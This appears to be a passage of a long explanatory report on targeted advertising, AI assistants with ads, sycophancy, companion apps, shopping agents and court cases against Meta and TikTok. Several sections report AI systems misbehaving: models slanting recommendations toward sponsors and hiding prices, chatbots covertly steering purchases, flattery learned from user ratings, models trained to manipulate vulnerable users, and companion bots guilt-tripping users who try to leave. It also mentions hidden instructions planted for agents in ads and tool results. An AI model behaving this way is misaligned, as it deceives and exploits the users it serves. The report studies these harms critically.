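A language model could cheaply write a different message for each viewer, which AdLlama doesn't do, but experiments disagree about how much more persuasive this would make the messages. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or values were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Their studies had a total of 1,788 participants and included ads for consumer products. However, the studies relied largely on participants' own ratings of the messages, which may not predict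 what people would buy.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no such advantage in a larger experiment on political opinions, also published in 2024. They had GPT-4 use personal details about some of their 8,587 participants to write a message for each of those people. These messages shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for messages written without personal details, a difference that chance could easily explain.

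Findings about politics may not apply to shopping, and both teams used models that are now far out of date. But if the second result also holds for ads, personal data would be more useful for choosing who sees an ad than for writing its text. The gambling example needed no personalised text.

### Deepfake endorsements

Scammers also use generative AI to make deepfakes, which are fake videos or recordings of real people. In 2025, they used deepfake videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist associated with Goldman Sachs, in Instagram ads that led investors to fraudulent WhatsApp groups (Fortune, 2025).

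The Tech Transparency Project, Campaign for Accountability's research arm, identified 63 scam advertisers that had together run more than 150,000 political ads on Meta's platforms and spent $49 million (*TTP Report*, 2025). Many promised older people Medicare or Social Security benefits that didn't exist. Some of the ads used deepfakes of politicians and of Elon Musk, according to the project's *Broken Promises*. Meta disabled some of the accounts, but in some cases only after they had spent over $1 million.

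Swindlers probably wouldn't keep spending so much unless the ads earned more than they cost. But the spending also covers ads without deepfakes, so it doesn't show how much the deepfakes contributed. Investment fraud can be very profitable with ordinary impostors. In March 2025, American prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from a Chinese stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram ads. The ads led to WhatsApp groups where people in China posed as American investment advisers. To measure what a deepfake adds, researchers could show people harmless mock ads with and without a fake endorsement and compare how many try to sign up.

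### Deception, and purchases people are glad they made

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency. That was about eight times as much as in 2020. AARP notes that people reported shopping scams most often.

The $2.1 billion total includes scams that began with a message from a stranger or a friend's hacked account, as well as those that began with ads. It also leaves out most victims' losses, because most victims never report them. PPC Land (2026) mentions a 2021 study that put the reporting rate for mass-market fraud at 4.8%. Dividing $2.1 billion by that rate gives about $44 billion, but people who lose their savings are probably more likely to report it than people who lose $30 on a fake handbag, so that estimate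 would be too high.

Targeting isn't responsible for all of these losses either, since scammers reach people in many other ways. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 17% of American adults surveyed in June 2026 said they had lost money to a scam. Those aged 60 and over were more likely than younger adults to face attempts every day, but the question about attempts also covered calls, texts and emails.

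Whether an ad harms a buyer depends partly on whether they would still have wanted the product after learning what the ad left out. A rise in clicks or sales isn't evidence of harm, because an ad that changes what someone buys does them no harm if they are glad of the purchase.

Asking people whether they like an ad is a poor way to find out whether it harms them. In the Facebook audit by Ali and colleagues, participants disliked 49% of the deceptive ads they rated and 29% of the ordinary ones. They did not dislike about half of the deceptive ads, perhaps because the deception had worked. Refunds and complaints are better evidence, but they miss people who never realise they were deceived, such as someone who buys a useless supplement, recovers from a cold and then recommends it to friends.

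Gambling ads are the hardest to classify, because the same offer can please one person and harm another. Petrovskaya and colleagues cite a British survey from 2019–20 in which 30% of current gamblers said an ad, promotion or sponsorship had led them to spend money they hadn't planned to. Some of them no doubt enjoyed the unplanned bet, but others may have been trying to stop gambling.

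## What changes when the advertising is inside an AI assistant?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and by October it was selling them in 89 countries. As with ads in a feed, software predicts who will respond and an auction sells the space. But people go to an assistant for advice, and the company that runs it could let advertisers pay to influence that advice as well as to appear beneath it. OpenAI promises not to do this. Experiments with other chatbots suggest that paid advice would sell far more products than ordinary ads do, and that most people wouldn't notice the advice had been paid for.

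### What OpenAI has promised

ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on its free tier and on Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the United States. It doesn't show them to subscribers on the Plus, Pro and business plans, or on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

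OpenAI set out its advertising principles in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Under these principles, ads are labelled and separate from answers, and do not influence them. Advertisers cannot read conversations, and users can turn off personalisation. OpenAI also says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, an unusual promise for a company that sells ads.

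Some of the other rules have loosened. At first, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, it was accepting some ads for health and finance products and had changed its rules four times since March. Accepting health ads doesn't necessarily mean showing them beside conversations about health, and OpenAI said in October that its checks still keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. But someone planning a week of dinners may be worried about their weight without mentioning it, and WeightWatchers already advertises on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a critical commentary, warns against relying on such assurances, because technology companies have a long history of putting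 advertising revenue before ethics.

Targeting has become more precise too. In February, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By the end of August, it offered "custom audiences", a feature that on other platforms lets advertisers upload lists of their customers. In most campaigns by then, advertisers paid for clicks or had the software optimise for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Software that optimises for purchases can target vulnerable buyers without being instructed to, as in the gambling example, unless another check prevents it.

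The ads have also become more prominent. They began as a sponsored link with a small picture below the answer. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a larger visual format, which OpenAI planned to test first while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes it as filling the processing time between prompts, when the user has little else to look at. A format with several images followed on 26 October. OpenAI can now also rewrite an advertiser's headline, resize its pictures and translate its text, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

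How often ChatGPT users see ads depends on what they discuss. In one dataset of American desktop users, ads appeared in 47% of conversations about video games (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a large-scale study for Brookings, an American research institute, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. Such outside research is valuable because advertisers can't see the conversations and users can't see each other's ads, so only OpenAI has all the data.

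### How an ad gets into a conversation

OpenAI described its ad software on its engineering blog on 21 October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps. Suppose someone asks for a week of cheap dinners for a family of five. The ad software turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers like those a feed uses to match posts with people, then retrieves ads that might fit. A language model trained for the task reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Other programs check each candidate's relevance and likely engagement, enforce OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's budget, and remove duplicates. An auction tool, not the language model, then sets the placement and price. A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the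 ad appears below the reply.

Advertisers provide the budgets and can describe the conversations they hope to appear in, but OpenAI treats those descriptions only as hints and decides which ad to match with each conversation. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's ad managers defend this arrangement by saying that advertisers never see the conversation.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It gives no formula, but the textbook version multiplies each bid by relevance to get a score, much as Meta's auction uses the predicted chance of a response. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

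price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a bank bids $6 with a relevance of 0.5. The scores are 3.6 and 3.0, so the meal-kit company wins and pays 3.0 ÷ 0.9 = $3.33 for a click. The formula rewards relevance, but a relevant ad isn't necessarily good for the user. For example, a payday loan could be extremely relevant to a conversation about an overdue electricity bill.

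The advertising models and code are separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies. This protects users because an advertiser's bid can't alter an answer as ChatGPT writes it. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes Asad Awan, who works on OpenAI's ads, telling reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

Even if the ads and the assistant run on separate software, the same company can design both to serve its goals. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of the assistant. When a user asks how to start running, one gives a training plan and the other also offers to help choose shoes. The second version would lead to more conversations about shopping, and so more chances to show ads, even though no ad influenced any answer. If managers counted ad revenue when choosing between versions, advertising would gradually shape the assistant. There is no public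 evidence that OpenAI does this, and its promise about time spent would rule out part of it. Publishing the metrics it uses to approve new versions would be a good way to settle the matter.

Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, points to another gap. OpenAI reserves the right to add new ad formats and new ways for businesses to talk to users, so the product could change while the promises stay the same. The company reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring about visible ads, but trust measures are a poor way to detect influence that people can't see.

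### The case for letting advertisers pay

Advertising can fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. A year of ChatGPT Go costs $96 in the United States, which is a lot for many of the people who could use a free tutor, translator or adviser. OpenAI says advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week and lets it give free users more messages. If the ads don't affect the answers, the earlier experiments on Facebook suggest that most users will lose little by seeing them.

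At the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. The average is higher among people who see ads, because subscribers, children and users in many countries didn't see any. But total ad revenue is far below the $14 billion that OpenAI's internal documents projected it would lose by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern's commentary, so ads probably pay for only a modest part of free access today.

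OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to earn more from each conversation. It has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years, and AdExchanger notes that Meta took 17 years to earn that much in a year from ads. Advertisers also usually pay more to reach people with money to spend, so the poorest users would bring in the least, even though their access is the best argument for ads.

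Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials contrasting its ad-free assistant, Claude, with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web (2026). Being ad-free doesn't by itself provide a free service to a billion people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling".

### An adviser that can also sell

People tell an assistant things that the operator of a feed can only guess. A betting company's software might infer a gambling problem from late-night clicks, but someone who asks an assistant how to tell his wife about a gambling debt has disclosed the problem himself. People increasingly use ChatGPT for personal matters. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports, using OpenAI's data, that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that requests for advice overtook requests for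 help with writing.

Software can also identify something to sell in a conversation that isn't about shopping. Microsoft engineers describe such a system in *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). One component assesses whether an ad would be welcome, and another uses the question, the answer and the earlier conversation to predict what the user might buy. The paper reports that in a live test, the system raised a measure of ad revenue by 22% and the share of conversations with ads by 74%. Neither figure measures whether users welcomed the extra ads.

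The seller can also sound like the adviser. OpenAI's ad managers want ads to be "very native" to ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent that a business pays for. Customers in a shop know that the salesperson answering their questions is there to sell. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes getting honest advice from ChatGPT may carry their trust over to a sponsored agent with a similar style, even if it is clearly labelled.

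A company could also show no separate ad and let sponsorship change the assistant's answer instead. If a user asks for three hotels, the assistant could put a sponsor's hotel first, describe it more warmly or fail to mention that it is next to a motorway. An outsider would struggle to detect this because every user gets a different answer, there is often no single right one, and a public ad library would have no record of it.

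### Would people notice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this kind of selling with 2,012 people. Each participant chose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When the search engine gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade them to.

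If sponsorship had no effect, participants would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Better placement in the search results therefore made little difference, while the chatbot's persuasion roughly tripled the rate. Most participants didn't realise that the chatbot was steering them. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence, and when the researchers told the model to hide that it was steering people, fewer than one in ten noticed.

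A free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people might resist more if they were spending $800 on a mattress. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and participants may not have lost much. Real sponsors might be different, since a company with a poor product has more reason to pay for recommendations. The result is still alarming for anyone who relies on labels, because people who see that a company paid may still believe the argument for its product.

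In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 179 people use a chatbot, some versions of which worked personalised product ads into their answers. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred answers with hidden ones, perhaps partly because recommending a specific product sounds more helpful than giving general advice. *Ads for Agents* (2026) also reports from earlier studies that users often miss ads in chatbot answers even when the answers carry a disclosure. ChatGPT's current ads appear outside the answer, so they should be easier to recognise than the ads in these experiments.

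Language models may not reliably refuse when a company tells them to slant their recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's, and most of the models favoured the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24% of comparisons. Newer models have replaced all three, and none of these tests examined what ChatGPT does with its real advertisers. The results still suggest that honest recommendations depend on what the company tells its model to do.

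### When users reward flattery

An assistant can learn to please people at their own expense even if it carries no ads. After basic training, companies commonly improve an assistant by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better and training the model to produce more of what they prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Training on these choices can therefore teach an assistant to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

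On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to reverse the update because the model had become too flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

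A simplified formula shows how that could happen:

reward = quality + w × chance of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user tells an assistant they plan to leave a steady job to sell candles. An honest answer has a quality of 0.8 and a 55% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.5 and a 75% chance. Each answer's score is its quality plus w times its chance of a thumbs-up. If w is 1, the honest answer scores 1.35 and the flattering one 1.25. If w is 2, the honest answer scores 1.9 and the flattering one 2.0. The higher weight favours flattery, although nobody has asked for it and each thumbs-up may be sincere.

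OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to those results. It had no specific test for sycophancy and said it would add one. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so advertising can't have caused the problem.

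Training on approval could also teach a model to treat vulnerable people worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. One model advised a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week. An ordinary safety test would probably miss this, since 98 out of 100 conversations would look fine. But the researchers wrote the vulnerable users' reactions, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour without measuring how often real users reward such advice.

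Experiments on real people have found milder harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They still rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

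This differs a little from the two-selves model, in which the considered self knows when it has had enough. People who have just been told they were right about a quarrel may neither want to end the conversation nor regret it later. Asking users for their considered opinion is a sensible check on an endless feed, but it could therefore make flattery worse.

### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

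Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so the relationship itself keeps people coming back. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how chatbots in six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells from users. In 37% of cases, the chatbot gave a reply the researchers classed as manipulative, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret it hadn't shared yet. The chatbot in one app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, which suggests that the technology doesn't make such replies inevitable.

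The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Some tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves, so this is clearer evidence of unwanted use than most session data provides. However, 14 times a very short period may be only a few minutes, and participants had no long attachment to the chatbot. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, an effect that session length alone wouldn't reveal.

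We can't tell from the audit whether anyone designed these replies. A developer might have written an instruction to keep users talking, or training on engagement might have favoured clingy replies. A language model could also have learned them from fiction, where lovers rarely part casually.

Whether companion chatbots harm people overall is a separate question. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a four-week trial with 981 ChatGPT users, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this isn't strong evidence of harm. Both findings could also be true if chatbot conversations relieve loneliness in the short term but gradually replace friendships.

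### Agents that spend the user's money

If an assistant gives slanted advice and can also buy things, its purchases will be slanted too. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse the web, send emails and pay for things through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a rival called Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up in its first month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

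A good purchasing agent could protect people from much of what earlier sections describe, because it doesn't get tired and can read the cancellation terms. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop in a mock online store with randomly varied prices, positions and labels. The models were less likely to buy a product if it had a "sponsored" tag, but their choices depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page. In Microsoft's simulated *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of better ones.

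Sellers will learn to exploit such habits. *Ads for Agents* examined ads aimed at AI agents. Many agents use outside tools through a common standard called MCP, and some of those tools now insert ads into the results the model reads. It confirmed 101,363 connection points for such tools and measured the ads in their results. The user may never see an ad that influenced the agent's choice. Attackers can also buy ordinary web ads that contain hidden instructions for agents.

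The company that runs the agent may also have its own interests. Suppose one kettle costs $40 and earns the company nothing, while an equally good one costs $46 and earns it a 5% commission. If the agent buys the second, the user spends $6 more and the company makes $2.30. The user is unlikely to find out, because they delegated the purchase to avoid comparing kettles.

When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each sale and said the fee didn't influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same item, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout. This would often be convenient for buyers, but it also favoured merchants who paid OpenAI.

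Dots users pay a subscription and see no ads in ChatGPT, so OpenAI has some reason to serve them well. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertisers, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI products to personalise ads on its social networks. An agent from such a company could make every purchase in the user's interest and still help advertisers, because each errand adds to what the company knows about the user. Bias in the purchases is easier to test for than this use of data. An auditor could give an agent the same errand many times, randomly change which seller pays a commission, and check whether the agent favours whichever seller is paying.

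## What did the companies know, and what have courts decided?

Meta's documents show that by 2018 its staff had described some of its apps' features as "addictive-like", and that by 2022 they had estimated how many teenagers showed signs of problematic use. In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against the company, which has since agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle similar claims by American states. The documents are strong evidence of what Meta knew, but both they and the verdicts are weaker evidence of how much harm its apps do.

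### What Meta's staff measured

Most of these documents became public through lawsuits. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court describes many of them in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), his August ruling in state attorney general Raúl Torrez's case against Meta.

"Late Night Use", an internal Meta presentation from August 2022, gives the clearest figures. Over one week, 18.3% of the teenagers using Instagram showed behaviour that Meta associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. The presentation was one of Meta's own exhibits, so it wasn't just evidence that opposing lawyers selected to make the company look bad.

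Meta's 18.3% is far above the 2% of adult Instagram users who had symptoms of possible addiction in Anderson and Wood's survey. Both figures could be right, because Meta counted behaviour among teenagers, while Anderson and Wood asked adults about symptoms such as withdrawal.

Other documents concern design. "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation that drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies, says that notifications, comments and likes encourage teenagers to keep coming back. A diagram in it linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Staff also warned in the presentation that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable", because the part of the brain that restrains impulses is still maturing. In June 2023, staff noted that engagement played an especially large part in ranking teenagers' feeds. Witnesses also described a 2018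 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

According to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, Mark Zuckerberg said in a video deposition that people sometimes use "addictive" colloquially, but that Meta was not trying to make its products addictive and he did not think they worked that way. Meta's lawyers said the company keeps improving safety and already addresses compulsive use.

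In 2020, Meta ran its own deactivation experiment for a study code-named Project Mercury. Its researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The study became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts suing Meta. The districts allege that Meta halted the work and blamed the findings on negative media coverage, although some staff privately defended the findings. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

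The objection about media coverage has some force, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them, and know they have just quit, may report feeling better for that reason alone. The larger trial by Allcott and colleagues was less open to this objection and still found a small benefit. Project Mercury therefore adds little to what researchers now know about Facebook's effects, and matters more as evidence that Meta had such a result in 2020 and didn't publish it.

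### The safety change that TikTok held back

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential internal TikTok report. Android Authority's *TikTok knowingly lied about how its algorithm led to a suicide* (2026) summarises the findings. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop harmful videos from overwhelming people's feeds. It kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version to measure how the change affected the number of daily users.

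One of those 15 million was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old whose feed filled with more than 7,500 videos about depression, loneliness and suicide. He took his own life in February 2022. TikTok's algorithm and safety teams found in a review that the protections had not applied to his account "by design", because he was in the control group. Weeks after TikTok finished its investigation, its chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress that the safety of teenagers was a top priority. When members later asked in writing whether tests of the algorithm had ever harmed users, TikTok replied that its guidelines applied to all content, and did not mention the experiment. TikTok says safety remains a top priority and that it continues to invest in it.

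Holdout groups are standard practice, and Moehring and colleagues want the law to require them. But researchers testing a medical treatment would need participants' consent, would measure harm, and would be expected to stop if the control group were clearly suffering. They would also leave no more people untreated than necessary.

TikTok probably didn't need a control group of 15 million. If 60% of its 150 million users open the app on a given day, the standard error of the difference in that share between the control group and everyone else is about 0.013 percentage points. With a control group of 150,000, it would be about 0.13 points, which is still precise enough to detect a change of half a point. TikTok could have detected all but tiny effects on use while leaving one hundredth as many people without the protection.

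The review is good evidence of what Nasca saw and why he saw it. It can't show what would have happened if he had been in the other group, so it can't prove the claim in Android Authority's headline that the algorithm led to his suicide. The experiment could provide better evidence about the risk. Because TikTok assigned people at random, it could compare how often each group searched for self-harm or reported distressing videos. There is no public sign that it has done so.

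### What can an internal document prove?

Internal documents can show what particular people at a company believed on a particular date. This matters in court, where a company's liability may depend on what it knew and what it told the public. Such documents are especially credible when they record something the company had a reason to deny.

Internal company documents are much less reliable as measurements than as evidence of what the companies knew. Lawyers and leakers select them from an enormous archive, and readers rarely see memos from colleagues who disagreed. A designer who calls a feature "addictive-like" is not diagnosing addiction. Internal estimates can also be rough, as Meta says of its staff's estimate of income from scam ads. However, the company holds the rest of the archive, so if a selection is misleading, it can publish the full study with its methods and data. That would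 be more convincing than a spokesman's statement that the work was flawed.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of thousands of lawsuits by individuals to reach trial concerned a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million after finding that Meta and YouTube had harmed her, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported.

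She sued for negligence, which meant showing that a company had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial cause of her injury. In a California civil trial, each point need only be more likely than not, and only nine of the twelve jurors need to agree. Her claim concerned the design of the services, and the young people bringing these cases blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict anyone and say they have acted to make them safe for young people.

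In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Judges ruling on such requests usually ask whether the jury had enough evidence for its decision, not whether they would have made the same one. Meta appealed in July, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the company is challenging the finding that it built its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing.

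### The New Mexico rulings

A Santa Fe jury had found against Meta one day earlier, on different legal grounds. New Mexico had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law, accusing Meta of misleading the public about risks to young people, including sexual exploitation. The jurors took less than a day to decide after a trial of nearly seven weeks, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*.

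The judge then told jurors to count the violations by working out how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used Meta's platforms because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The jury settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. This figure counted young people whom Meta had misled, so jurors didn't have to find that 75,000 teenagers had become depressed or used Instagram compulsively.

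In May, Biedscheid heard the second phase of the case without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but may not close it. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and decided that Meta's pollution was the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children.

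| Ruling in 2026 | Claim | What the state or plaintiff had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March | Negligence | Careless design was a substantial cause of one woman's injuries | $6 million |
| New Mexico, March | Unfair practices | Meta misled young users about risks | $375 million |
| New Mexico, August | Public nuisance | Meta contributed substantially to harm across the community | $567 million fund |

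In the August ruling, which deals most directly with the science, Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, who reviewed the medical literature and analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. Ward estimated that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression wouldn't have had them without social media, and that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem because of it.

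These effects are large. If 30% of teenagers have symptoms of depression and social media accounts for 26% of those cases, removing it would cut the rate to about 22%. If symptoms follow a bell curve, that requires an average improvement of about 0.24 standard deviations, which is four times the benefit of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial and nearly three times the estimated harm from Facebook's arrival at American colleges.

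Ward's estimate covers years of exposure to every social network, so it could be correct even though it is larger than both. But a survey taken at one time is a poor way to find out, because it can't separate the effects of social media from unhappy teenagers' tendency to use it more. Adjusting for answers to the survey's other questions doesn't solve that problem.

Three experts for Meta testified that studies hadn't definitively established that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and noted that none of them regularly treats patients. A doctor who treats patients can describe how social media figures in a child's illness, but cannot observe how that child would have fared without it.

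He also recognised that poverty, violence and other companies' apps contribute to the crisis. Under New Mexico law, a cause doesn't have to be the only one, and IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* highlights his use of a related rule, that someone who injures an unusually vulnerable person is still responsible for the injury. But he reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market, and limited it to five years of spending instead of the fifteen an expert for the state had proposed. Meta has said it will appeal.

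### Settlements and partial wins

Most of the cases that followed ended without a verdict. In August, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion and promised new protections for children, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland. According to later reports, it was worth up to $18 billion and included nearly all states and territories, but not New Mexico or Florida.

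A second trial in Los Angeles was to test the claims of two teenagers, who said they had begun using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube settled first, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), and Meta settled with the second teenager two days after jury selection began. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026), and this ended the trial. The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies.

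Settlements are poor evidence of what a jury would have decided. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, reports that the Oakland case could have cost Meta as much as $1.4 trillion. A 2% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $28 billion, so a company that was almost certain of winning might still settle for $17 billion. A real award would probably have been far below the maximum, but the same reasoning applies to any very large possible loss. Families also have reason to settle, since appeals can take years.

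Meta has had only partial success in court. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the Oakland cases, dismissed some of the design claims against the social media companies, including those about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. She let others continue, such as those about weak parental controls. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's strictest proposals for checking users' ages and ordered no changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations.

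New Mexico won a much larger penalty in October 2026, when another judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. That case was about Facebook's privacy promises, not compulsive use. The jurors rejected the state's argument that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful posts (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta says it will appeal.

### Is an endless feed a product or a publication?

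Many of these cases depend on whether a court treats a feed as a product the company designed or as material it published. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a dangerous video, people harmed by it generally can't sue the platform for carrying it. The First Amendment separately protects a company's own speech, including its editorial choices.

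Lawyers therefore sue over what the company itself did. New Mexico's first claim concerned Meta's own statements about safety, and the National Law Review describes this approach as effectively sidestepping Section 230. For claims about design, courts ask whether the duty that the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. Biedscheid cited three decisions from elsewhere:

- In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The alleged danger came from the filter and from the app's rewards, not from anybody's post.
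- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old whose feed had included a video of a "Blackout Challenge". It held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't cover them.
- In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court let the state sue TikTok over features intended to keep young people on the app, because the claim rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe product.

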